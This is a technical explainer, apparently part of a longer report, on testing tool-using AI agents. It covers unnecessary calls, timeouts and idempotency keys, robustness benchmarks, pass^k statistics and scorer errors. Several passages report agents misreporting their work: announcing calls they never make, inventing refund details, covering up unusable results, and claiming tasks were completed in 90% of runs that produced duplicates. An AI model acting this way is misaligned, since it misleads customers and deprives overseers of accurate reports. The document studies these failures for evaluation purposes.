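The six open models in the study called tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive led them to make fewer calls, but they also skipped calls they needed. On average, the models made about 0.55 fewer calls per easy task and lost 6 percentage points of accuracy. On hard tasks they made only 0.35 fewer calls and lost 11 points.

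Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool prevented some unnecessary calls. But it also lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, because the model repeatedly wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't call it.

Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally before it starts to write, to predict whether the model would fail a task without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. This shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that a model uses it when choosing whether to call a tool. The paper's title goes further than this result by saying that models "already know" when to call tools.

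The researchers used a classifier to predict whether the model needed a tool for each task, then started the model's reply with a sentence stating that prediction. This reduced tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so developers who rent a proprietary model can't use it.

When2Tool counts a call as unnecessary if the model can answer correctly without it. That makes sense for arithmetic but not for refunds, where a shop needs the agent to check the payments even if it would have guessed right. The shop should decide which calls are required and count unnecessary calls only among the rest.

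### The cheapest test for each failure

An evaluator can test for most of these failures without an LLM judge. Several of these tests need only the log, and the others need a simulated tool or a few extra questions.

| Failure | In the double-charge example | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| The model skips a call | The agent confirms two payments without looking | List the compulsory calls for each task and search the log for them |
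| The model announces a call but never makes it | "I'll check your payments now", and then an answer | Search for runs that mention a tool but have no executed call to it |
| A harness setting blocks all calls | No run contains a call, but the answers look normal | After every change of settings, run one task that nobody could solve without a tool |
| The model doesn't open a saved result | The payment list stays in an unopened file | Log which files the agent reads |
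| The model ignores a result | The records show one payment, and the agent agrees that there were two | Have a simulated tool return an unexpected value, then look for it in the answer or the next call |
| The model invents details | The agent promises the money by Thursday | Compare the numbers, dates and references in the answer with the results |
| The model covers up an unusable result | The payment number is blacked out, and the agent supplies one | Return the status "ok" without the value |
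| The model uses the wrong record | The agent reads another customer's payments | Compare the customer in the result with the customer in the conversation |
| The model makes a needless call | The agent fetches payments to explain a word | Add questions that need no tool and count the calls |

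## Testing with failing tools, changed interfaces and difficult users

An agent may handle every refund correctly while its tools work and its customers explain themselves, then fail when a payment service times out or a customer leaves out the order number. To measure this, a tester runs each task twice, once under normal conditions and once with a single disturbance, and compares the results. The model, the starting database and the rest of the harness stay the same, so a consistent difference must come from the disturbance. Engineers call the method fault injection when the disturbance is a deliberate failure. A common summary is the ratio of the two scores:

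$$R = \frac{A_{\text{disturbed}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

The ratio of an agent's success rate on disturbed tasks to its success rate on clean ones means little without the clean score, because an agent that does worse under both conditions can have the higher ratio. An agent that completes 90% of clean tasks and 72% of disturbed ones has a ratio of 0.80, while one that completes 40% and 38% has a ratio of 0.95. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose by a third, from three of 234 tasks with cooperative customers to four with impatient ones.

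### A refund that times out

Suppose the payment service sends the €40 for P882, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees only a timeout. Retrying may pay the customer twice, but telling them the refund failed would misinform them. This example assumes the tool wouldn't block a second refund, though some payment systems would. According to Adyen's *API idempotency*, for instance, the company's accounting rules prevent most double processing of this kind.

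The agent can avoid both mistakes by checking the shop's records before it tries again. If the refund is there, the agent tells the customer. But if the original request is still in progress, the check finds nothing, the agent sends another refund, and both refunds go through.

A unique request key, usually called an idempotency key, also covers that case. The harness attaches the key to the first request and to every retry, so the payment service can recognise a repeat. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company saves the first result for each key and returns it when the key is reused. If the amount or another parameter has changed, Stripe returns an error. Stripe may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it treats a repeat as a new request after the key is deleted. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that the longest possible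 delay between two attempts must therefore be shorter than the time the server keeps the key.

The harness also has to reuse the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and a time period. A retry in the next time period would get a different key unless the harness had saved the first one.

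A test can show the agent the same timeout in three situations that it can't tell apart, and count the refunds once every pending request has finished:

| What the agent does after the timeout | Refund never started | Refund went through | Refund still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the same key | one refund | one refund | one refund |
| Retries without a key | one refund | two refunds | two refunds |
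| Checks the records and retries if it finds nothing | one refund | one refund | two refunds |
| Tells the customer that the refund failed | no refund | one refund, customer misinformed | one refund, customer misinformed |
| Passes the case to a person | no refund yet | one refund | one refund |

An agent that always gave up would look safe if the test left out the situation in which the refund never started. In that situation, though, a retry without a key produces exactly one refund, so an agent can get the right result by luck. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore scores whether the agent had good reason to retry separately from what the retry did. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence proves that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later.

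Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on such faults in a simulated environment called Limbo. It has six services, including billing, email and support tickets, and a log of every action that took effect. The scorer counts a duplicate even if the agent later reversed it, which a check of the final database would miss. These are the shares of runs with a duplicate for five of the models:

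| Model | Records show what happened | Request still in progress | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |

The strongest models nearly always checked the records before retrying, which worked when the records were up to date. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success message and has nothing to check. Calls to Li's refund tool are safe to repeat, so the duplicates came from other actions, such as emails and tickets.

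Li also proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicates when a request is still in progress, unless the shop knows how long a request can take. If a request never ran, the agent must eventually send another to finish the task. A slow request that hasn't taken effect by then looks the same to the agent, so it sends another and both take effect. Waiting before checking helps only if the longest possible delay is short. When delayed requests always took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84%.

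Request keys worked much better. Li changed the tools so that every write action accepted a key, and four models attached keys in 98% of runs with faults. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for requests still in progress and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. The remaining duplicates occurred when a model sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry.

Models can also confuse keys. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. Luna retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. If the harness attaches the key itself, as Li recommends, the model doesn't have to choose.

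The harness can also cause duplicates. When it automatically repeated every request that timed out, the share of runs in which each action took effect exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A test should include any automatic retries that the shop will use. It should also score the agent's final message, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

### Finding where a disturbed call went wrong

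A failed run doesn't show which part of the call the disturbance affected. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, divide a call into five stages: choosing the tool, understanding its schema, filling in the arguments, interpreting what comes back, and completing the task. Their benchmark has four families of disturbance, which affect different stages:

| Family | Example in the shop | Stages it mainly affects |
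|---|---|---|
| Interface | `issue_refund` gets an internal code as its name | Tool choice, schema |
| Request | The customer mentions another order that has nothing to do with the refund | Tool choice, schema, arguments |
| Returned data | The payment list lacks a field or contains an old value | Interpretation |
| Execution | The tool times out after returning part of the list | Interpretation |

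The four families contain 14 subtypes, each at three strengths. Zheng and colleagues ran seven models on 48 clean tasks and their disturbed versions, using 16 simulated tools. A program scored all 15,456 runs. The "clean" column below averages four sets of clean runs, one for each family. The "overall" column averages the four disturbed scores.

| Model | Clean | Interface | Request | Returned data | Execution | Overall |
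|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96.8% | 78.5% | 56.8% | 74.5% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.6% | 80.9% | 51.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 85.6% | 78.1% | 50.3% | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-Plus | 100% | 93.1% | 80.2% | 38.0% | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 90.0% | 74.8% | 48.1% | 63.7% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.7% | 95.8% | 78.3% | 31.9% | 61.6% | 66.9% |
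| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 64.8% | 66.4% |

Three models had perfect clean scores but differed by up to six points overall, so the clean test could not have separated them. DeepSeek V4 Flash's apparent improvement with a disturbed interface comes from averaging the clean scores. It got 100% of the clean interface tasks right but only 75% of the clean tasks used for returned data. When each disturbed score is divided by its matching clean score, the ratio is 0.96 for the interface and 0.43 for returned data.

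All seven models did worst on tasks that changed the data a tool returned, but some of those tasks may have been impossible. Models succeeded on 14.2% of tasks in the hardest subtype, which removes information from the result. A human reviewer checked 20 of the strongest versions and found the answer at least partly recoverable in only seven. When information is missing, a shop would want its agent to say that the payment list is incomplete, but the agent gets credit only for recovering the original answer.

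To diagnose a failure, the scorer starts from the visible error and works back to the earliest stage that could have caused it. If a vague description leads the agent to choose `cancel_order` for a refund, its arguments will also be wrong, but the scorer reports the wrong tool as the cause. Zheng and colleagues checked 98 diagnoses by asking whether correcting the reported error would have made the run succeed. It would have in 71 cases, including all 48 with a single error, but in none of the 22 with several independent errors.

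The diagnosis can also keep a developer from fixing the wrong thing. Many runs with disturbed requests ended in wrong arguments, but the scorer traced these failures to the choice of tool. As the diagnosis would suggest, GPT-5.4 Mini completed 21 of 30 tasks with or without instructions to reason carefully about arguments. On tasks with disturbed interfaces, adding clear names beside the obscure ones raised its score from 21 to 30 out of 30, though the new names largely undid the disturbance.

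Two disturbances together can reduce success more than either one alone. At medium strength, average success was 44.8% with two disturbances and 62.1% with only the harder of the two. A shop should therefore also test a few likely pairs, such as a vague request followed by an incomplete payment list. It would need its own test for double refunds, because ToolRobustBench's tools don't change any records.

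### Tools that no longer match their descriptions

A tool can also change without anyone updating its schema. Suppose `issue_refund` starts to read amounts in cents while its schema still specifies euros. The agent's call for 40 then matches the schema but refunds only 40 cents. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this specification drift and includes it among the five kinds of fault in its benchmark, ToolBench-X. Another is execution failure, in which a valid call reaches the tool but the tool times out, crashes or loses its connection.

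ToolBench-X has 1,106 tasks, most of which need four tools. Each keeps at least one way to reach the right answer, such as retrying, using another tool or converting a changed field. The researchers confirmed this by running a recovery path automatically and having people review the tasks. Twelve models took the test, including these:

| Model | Specification drift | Execution failure | All five kinds |
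|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 46.8% | 45.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8% | 35.8% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.8% | 35.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 33.2% | 41.0% |

These scores don't show how much accuracy each model lost when tools failed, because there are no scores with working tools to compare them with. Tian and colleagues made that comparison for five models on 200 of the tasks, and the models' accuracy was 35 to 50 percentage points higher when the tools worked.

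Changed results were the easiest fault in ToolBench-X, with an average score of 58.1%, unlike in ToolRobustBench. ToolBench-X mostly changes how a result is presented, for example by adding a unit or nesting the value inside another field, whereas ToolRobustBench may remove or replace the value. An agent that handles a reformatted payment list may still make mistakes when a payment is missing from it.

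After the first failed call, all twelve models most often retried the same tool, in 44% to 76% of runs, but retrying more often wasn't associated with higher accuracy. On the 200 tasks, Tian and colleagues gave models that had failed either a short explanation of the fault or ten more rounds without one. The explanation raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, and the extra rounds raised it by 3.5 to 11.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% with the explanation and 53.5% with the extra rounds. The models could often work around a fault once they were told what it was. Clear error messages from the shop's tools might also help, although the experiment also told the models that they had failed, and a real tool may be unable to detect the failure.

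ToolBench-X accepts a run if the final answer is right, so an agent could pass after repeating a write action that had already worked. To test refunds, it would also need to count completed actions, as Li does.

### Changes of format

A model may choose the right action but write the call in a format that the harness can't read. Patil and colleagues included a format-sensitivity test in BFCL version 4 but left it out of the overall score, so a model with a high score may still fail when given a new format.

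*Notation Matters* (2026) shows how to build a similar test. It takes about 2,040 BFCL tasks, rewrites their tool schemas in other formats, and explains the new format in the prompt. The model must also write its calls in the new format in single-turn tasks, but not in multi-turn tasks, where BFCL's scorer accepts only Python calls.

In a test of this kind, a difference in format can look like a difference in ability. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) examines a BFCL set-up that requires the tool's name in a field called `name`. A call that used `function_name` failed even if the tool and all the arguments were right. Added instructions led one 14-billion-parameter model to use the wrong field more often, and 48 of its previously correct answers became failures. Of those 48, 35 were correct apart from the field's name. They would still fail in a real harness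 that rejects `function_name`, but a developer could fix them by changing how the software reads calls. Scores with and without the field-name requirement are therefore both worth recording.

### Difficult customers

Unlike the simulated customers in τ-bench, real customers often don't know exactly what they want. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 1,000 real conversations between people and language models, and it found a difficulty such as missing or contradictory information in 22.6% of them. Their benchmark, RUT-Bench, has 234 tasks in 59 simulated environments. Each task comes in seven versions, one with a cooperative user and six in which a language model has rewritten the user's messages to add one difficulty. A run succeeds if the agent makes all the necessary calls in an allowed order and leaves the records in the right state.

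Yang and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows the success rates of two, with the ratio to the cooperative version in brackets:

| The customer... | Example in the shop | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | "You charged me twice for order A1047" | 44.0% | 41.9% |
| leaves out details | "You charged me twice" | 24.8% (0.56) | 23.5% (0.56) |
| asks for something that doesn't exist | "Use the express refund code" | 35.5% (0.81) | 19.7% (0.47) |
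| adds irrelevant information | A long story about the delivery | 38.5% (0.87) | 33.8% (0.81) |
| contradicts themselves | "Refund it, but don't change my payments" | 40.2% (0.91) | 32.5% (0.78) |
| changes the subject | "Also, where is my other parcel?" | 41.5% (0.94) | 37.6% (0.90) |
| is impatient or hostile | "Fix this now, you useless bot" | 37.2% (0.84) | 40.6% (0.97) |

Both models failed more than half the tasks even with a cooperative customer, so difficult customers explain only part of the failures. Yang and colleagues analysed the failures of four models and found that the most common mistake was making calls in the wrong order, often by changing a record before looking it up. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, such as GPT-5.4 completing only six fewer tasks when the customer changed the subject.

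GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score of the 19, at 37.3%. This score weights the seven versions equally, and six of them have difficult customers. If difficult customers made up 22.6% of conversations, with all six kinds equally common, the same results would give a score of about 42%. A shop can reweight the scores this way using its own records of customer messages.

Missing details caused the largest average loss in every group of models, but RUT-Bench may penalise some agents for being careful. It expects the agent to work out the missing detail from the conversation and, in its analysis of failures, criticises models for stopping to ask. The customer's messages are also written in advance, so an agent that asks for an order number may never get a useful answer. Asking is often right for a refund. If a customer with two recent orders says only "you charged me twice", an agent that guesses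 could refund the wrong one. The shop's test should mark which details the agent can look up and which it must ask for, and its simulated customer should be able to answer.

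## Repeated runs and how many tests are enough

An agent may refund P882 correctly in one run and refund both payments in the next, although the customer, the database and the settings are the same. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, but setting it to zero doesn't make runs identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature on the same 500 programming tasks, ten times each. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the scores varied about as much at temperature zero. At temperature zero, the remaining randomness comes from sources such as rounding and the way servers group requests. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agent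 then tried a different solution in each.

A lead of two or three points in a single run is weak evidence that one agent is better than another. With 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs was often about 1.5 points. For similar agents on a shop's set of 50 tasks, it would be nearly 5 points.

A model's score on a single task can vary between runs far more than its average score across tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

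### Estimating pass^k

A customer-service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k ("pass hat k") with τ-bench. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If the agent completes a task with probability $p$, its pass^k on that task is $p^k$.

A tester doesn't know $p$, only that $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded. Any $k$ of those runs are $k$ independent attempts, so the chance that all of them succeed is $p^k$. Averaging over every possible choice of $k$ runs doesn't change that expected value. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose them, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of those choices contain only successes, which gives the estimate:

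$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose the shop runs the double-charge task eight times and the agent succeeds six times. The estimated probability that the agent would succeed on all of four attempts is then 15/70, or about 0.21.

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power is simpler and gives 0.32, but this method's estimates are too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain why in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. If an agent succeeds half the time, its true pass^2 is 0.25. When it is run twice, both runs succeed a quarter of the time, one succeeds half the time, and neither succeeds a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rate gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in these cases, for an average of 0.375. The formula above gives 1, 0 and 0, for the correct average of 0.25.

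The formula needs at least k runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that earlier runs must not affect later ones, so the harness has to restore the database between runs.

An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For the same eight runs, pass@4 is 1, because only two runs failed and any four must include a success. This measure suits programming tasks where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. It doesn't suit refunds, because a shop can't send four and keep the best one. The names pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse, and *Beyond pass@1* refers to τ-bench's pass^8 result as "pass@8".

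### How failures are spread over tasks

Two agents with the same average can have very different pass^k scores. If an agent succeeds on one task every time and on another 80% of the time, its average is 90%. Raising 0.9 to the fourth power gives 0.66, but the correct pass^4 is the average of $1^4$ and $0.8^4$, which is 0.70. The more the failures concentrate in a few tasks, the higher pass^k becomes:

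| Agent, with an average success rate of 90% | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 0.66 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 80% of the time on the rest | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, and never on the tenth | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If an agent always fails on the same kind of task, a developer can work around the problem, for instance by sending customers with those requests to a person. That doesn't work for an agent that fails 10% of the time on every kind of task, because the developer can't tell in advance which requests will fail.

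If four customers in a day each bring a task chosen at random, every agent in the table has a 0.66 chance of getting all four right. Pass^k does not measure this chance of a day without mistakes.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Had all the tasks been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have handled some tasks almost every time and failed often on others. Much stronger models have replaced it, but later tests found similar gaps. *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) has simulated customers order food, book restaurants and plan trips. The table shows two of its results beside two from Bjarnason and colleagues:

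| Model | Tasks | k | Average | At least one success in k | All k succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | *VitaBench*, several services at once | 4 | 30.0% | 61.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | *VitaBench*, deliveries | 4 | 54.0% | 85.0% | 23.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview | Programming | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2 | Programming | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

A model can be less consistent across repeated runs on harder tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted each task three times. It solved 18 of the 32 easy tasks at least once and 7 all three times. It solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once but only 1 all three times.

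### The Princeton study of reliability

A shop that calls an agent reliable probably means more than that it gives the same result twice. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, draw on how engineers assess aircraft and nuclear plants. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics:

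| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions and cost across identical runs | The agent refunds P882 in three runs and refuses in two |
| Robustness | Success with failing tools, changed interfaces or reworded requests against normal success | "You charged me twice" works, but "I paid double" doesn't |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence against its actual success | The agent is 95% sure of refunds that are often wrong |
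| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | The agent refunds more than the customer paid |

Outcome consistency uses the share of successful runs on each of $T$ tasks, $\hat{p}_t$:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

With five runs, a task gets a consistency score of 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The task also scores 1 if the agent fails every time, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate consistency from accuracy. An agent that refunds the wrong payment in every run therefore gets a perfect score, so the score is useful only alongside a success rate.

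The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the airline tasks of τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and calculations. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The study also repeated the tasks with reworded requests, altered tool interfaces and a 20% chance of injected faults.

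Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Several of the detailed findings concern tool calls:

- Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Order matters to a shop that requires `get_order` before any refund.
- Most models coped well with faults and altered interfaces, unlike the models in ToolBench-X. Rabanser and colleagues say that their own disturbances cover only some of what agents meet in practice. Rewording a request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA.
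- On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence hardly helped to separate successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better, so a shop shouldn't let the agent's own confidence decide which refunds a person checks.
- Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations on τ-bench, although the newest models broke rules much less often.

The gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the study defines reliability. A model that goes from always failing a task to always completing it scores no higher on outcome consistency, and one that goes from always failing to completing it half the time scores lower. Pass^k rises in both cases, so newer agents may still be more likely to complete the same refund five times in a row. The τ-bench results also rest on only 26 tasks, because the researchers left out 24 with known errors, and each benchmark used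 a single harness.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) suggests that better models can be much more consistent. It tested agents that look for the causes of software failures, running each case three times with a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in only some runs fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

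Milletarì and Kundu found a similar pattern when they compared Qwen 3.8 27B before and after further training on business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the kind of business, but its pass@5 showed no clear change. The training seems to have mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes complete. Both results come from narrow sets of tasks, so they don't overturn the Princeton finding, but they show that consistency can improve considerably.

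### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score but report safety separately. They call safety violations a "tail phenomenon", meaning that rare events account for most of the harm. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, and an average would hide it.

Suppose an agent scores 0.70 for consistency, 0.90 for robustness and 0.80 for predictability, an average of 0.80. In one run in a hundred, it also commits a violation of the highest severity. The study's safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, which here is 0.99. Including that score would raise the agent's average to 0.85, even though the agent occasionally does serious damage.

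Even when reported separately, the safety score can hide serious errors because it is an average. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of runs also scores 0.99. A shop should therefore directly count its most serious errors, such as refunds to the wrong customer.

### Longer tasks

A model's reliability on short tasks may say little about its reliability on long ones. *Beyond pass@1* sorted its 396 tasks by how long they would take a person, from under five minutes to over two hours. The ten models' average success rate was 52.1% on the longest tasks, about 24 points lower than on the shortest. Their partial-credit scores show that the fall depended heavily on the kind of work:

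| Kind of work | Under 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

One likely reason is that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. For a shop, the number of dependent calls is probably a better measure of a task's length than the minutes an employee would spend on it.

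The ranking of models also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks (94.9%) but fourth on the longest (66.7%). Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks, but 34.3% and 54.5% on the longest. A shop that chose between those two by testing them on three-call refunds could easily pick the worse one for twenty-call disputes.

Although the paper is about reliability over repeated runs, its tables by task length report average success rates rather than pass^k. They show that agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but not how much their results vary from run to run. The harness also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, which may have caused some of the failures on long tasks.

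The paper attributes the steeper decline to clustering, where one error makes another more likely. But if the error rate per call stays the same, clustering raises the share of error-free runs. Suppose an agent makes two calls and each fails 10% of the time. Then 81% of runs are error-free if the failures are independent, and 90% are if they always occur together, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs. A steeper decline has to come from a higher error rate per call on longer tasks.

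*Beyond pass@1* also recommends models whose success rates vary more between tasks on long work than on short work, because the best models showed this pattern. But the pattern isn't a separate reason to choose a model, since most of the extra variation follows from the lower average success rate on long work. DeepSeek V3, for example, succeeded on 93% of shorter tasks and 83% of longer ones, and a fall of that size would be enough to roughly double the variance.

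### When no test fails

If the agent handles ten different refund cases without a mistake, the usual formula gives its success rate a standard error of zero, as it does whenever every run succeeds. As Milletarì and Kundu note, that doesn't establish that the true success rate is 100%. An agent that fails 3% of the time would pass all ten cases 74% of the time.

A better method is to ask which failure rates could plausibly have produced a clean result. If each independent test fails with probability $q$, the chance of $N$ tests without a failure is $(1-q)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

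$$(1-q)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

An agent with a failure rate above this bound would produce a clean set of tests less than 5% of the time.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

An agent that gets one refund in four wrong could therefore still pass all ten tests. For larger sets, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same bound. Ruling out a failure rate one tenth as high takes about ten times as many tests, so rare but expensive errors are hard to rule out by testing alone.

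A failure doesn't make the test useless, but the shop then needs a larger set to support the same conclusion:

| Failures found | Tests needed to exclude a 5% failure rate | Tests needed to exclude a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The shop must choose the number of tests before it sees the results. Suppose it runs 59, finds one failure, and then adds 34 more to reach 93, the number that allows one failure. The agent now has two chances to pass. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would pass with a probability of about 7.5%, instead of the intended 5%.

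Small test sets that allow no failures also reject many good agents. An agent that fails only 1% of the time has about a 55% chance of completing 59 tests without a failure. A team that expects an agent of that quality should plan a larger set that allows a few failures. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a similar calculation, power analysis, to decide how many runs it takes to detect a difference between two agents.

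### Repeated runs are not new tasks

The bound assumes independent tests of the cases the agent will face. 299 runs of the double-charge task for order A1047 don't meet that condition. If every run succeeds, the shop knows that the agent handles this conversation reliably, but not whether it can help customers whose payments fill more than one page. If 10% of customers have that many payments and the agent always reads only the first page, it will fail 10% of customers despite the 299 clean runs.

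Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. For $M$ tasks with $n$ runs each, the variance of the average success rate is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{w}{Mn}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success probability across tasks, and $w$ is the average variance of a single run within a task. More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

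In a simulated example of 20 tasks run 20 times each, the average success rate was about 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. For estimating the agent's overall success rate, the 400 runs were about as informative as single runs of 46 different tasks.

*VitaBench* reports that averaging four runs instead of one reduced the squared error of its scores by 77.5%. Averaging four independent results always removes about three quarters of this error, and the reduction is slightly larger here because the samples came from a fixed pool of 32 runs. *VitaBench* measured the error against the average of those 32 runs on the same tasks, so the reduction doesn't show how well the scores predict success on other tasks.

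With a budget of 400 runs, a shop would learn most about its overall success rate by running 400 different cases once each. That would not measure consistency, since pass^k requires repeated runs of the same case. Running many cases a few times each is a reasonable compromise, provided that the shop counts cases and not runs. For instance, it could run 59 cases five times each and count a case as clean only if all five runs succeed. If all 59 are clean, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent's pass^5 is at least 95%.

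Comparisons between two versions of an agent should count cases in the same way. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves, then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that changed between two settings. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent consistent on nine tasks where it wasn't before, but inconsistent on two where it was. If the prompt made no difference, each of the 11 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 6.5% of the time. That is suggestive but not strong evidence. A split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur only 1.2% of the time.

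Different cases may also be less independent than they look. A developer might write five complaints and turn them into 60 cases by changing the names, dates and amounts. If the agent misunderstands one of the complaints, all 12 of its versions may fail together, so the set is closer to five tests than to 60. The shop can avoid much of this overlap by drawing cases at random from its own past complaints, with at most one from each customer. Random selection also keeps the mix of cases realistic. Extra runs can't make up for a type of case the set leaves out, such as customers who paid partly with a gift card.

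## Errors made by the scorer

The calculations for repeated runs assume that every verdict is right, but scorers make mistakes. A false pass accepts a run that failed, such as one where the agent refunded P882 without the confirmation the shop requires. A false fail rejects a run that succeeded, such as one where the agent wrote "forty euros" and the scorer searched its message for "40". Running more tests doesn't help much, because a scoring rule that is wrong about a case is usually wrong about it every time.

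### An audit of four benchmarks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read 496 complete runs and judge whether the agent had done what the user wanted. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). The work took 89 hours, about 11 minutes per run.

| Benchmark | How it scores | Model | Runs | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
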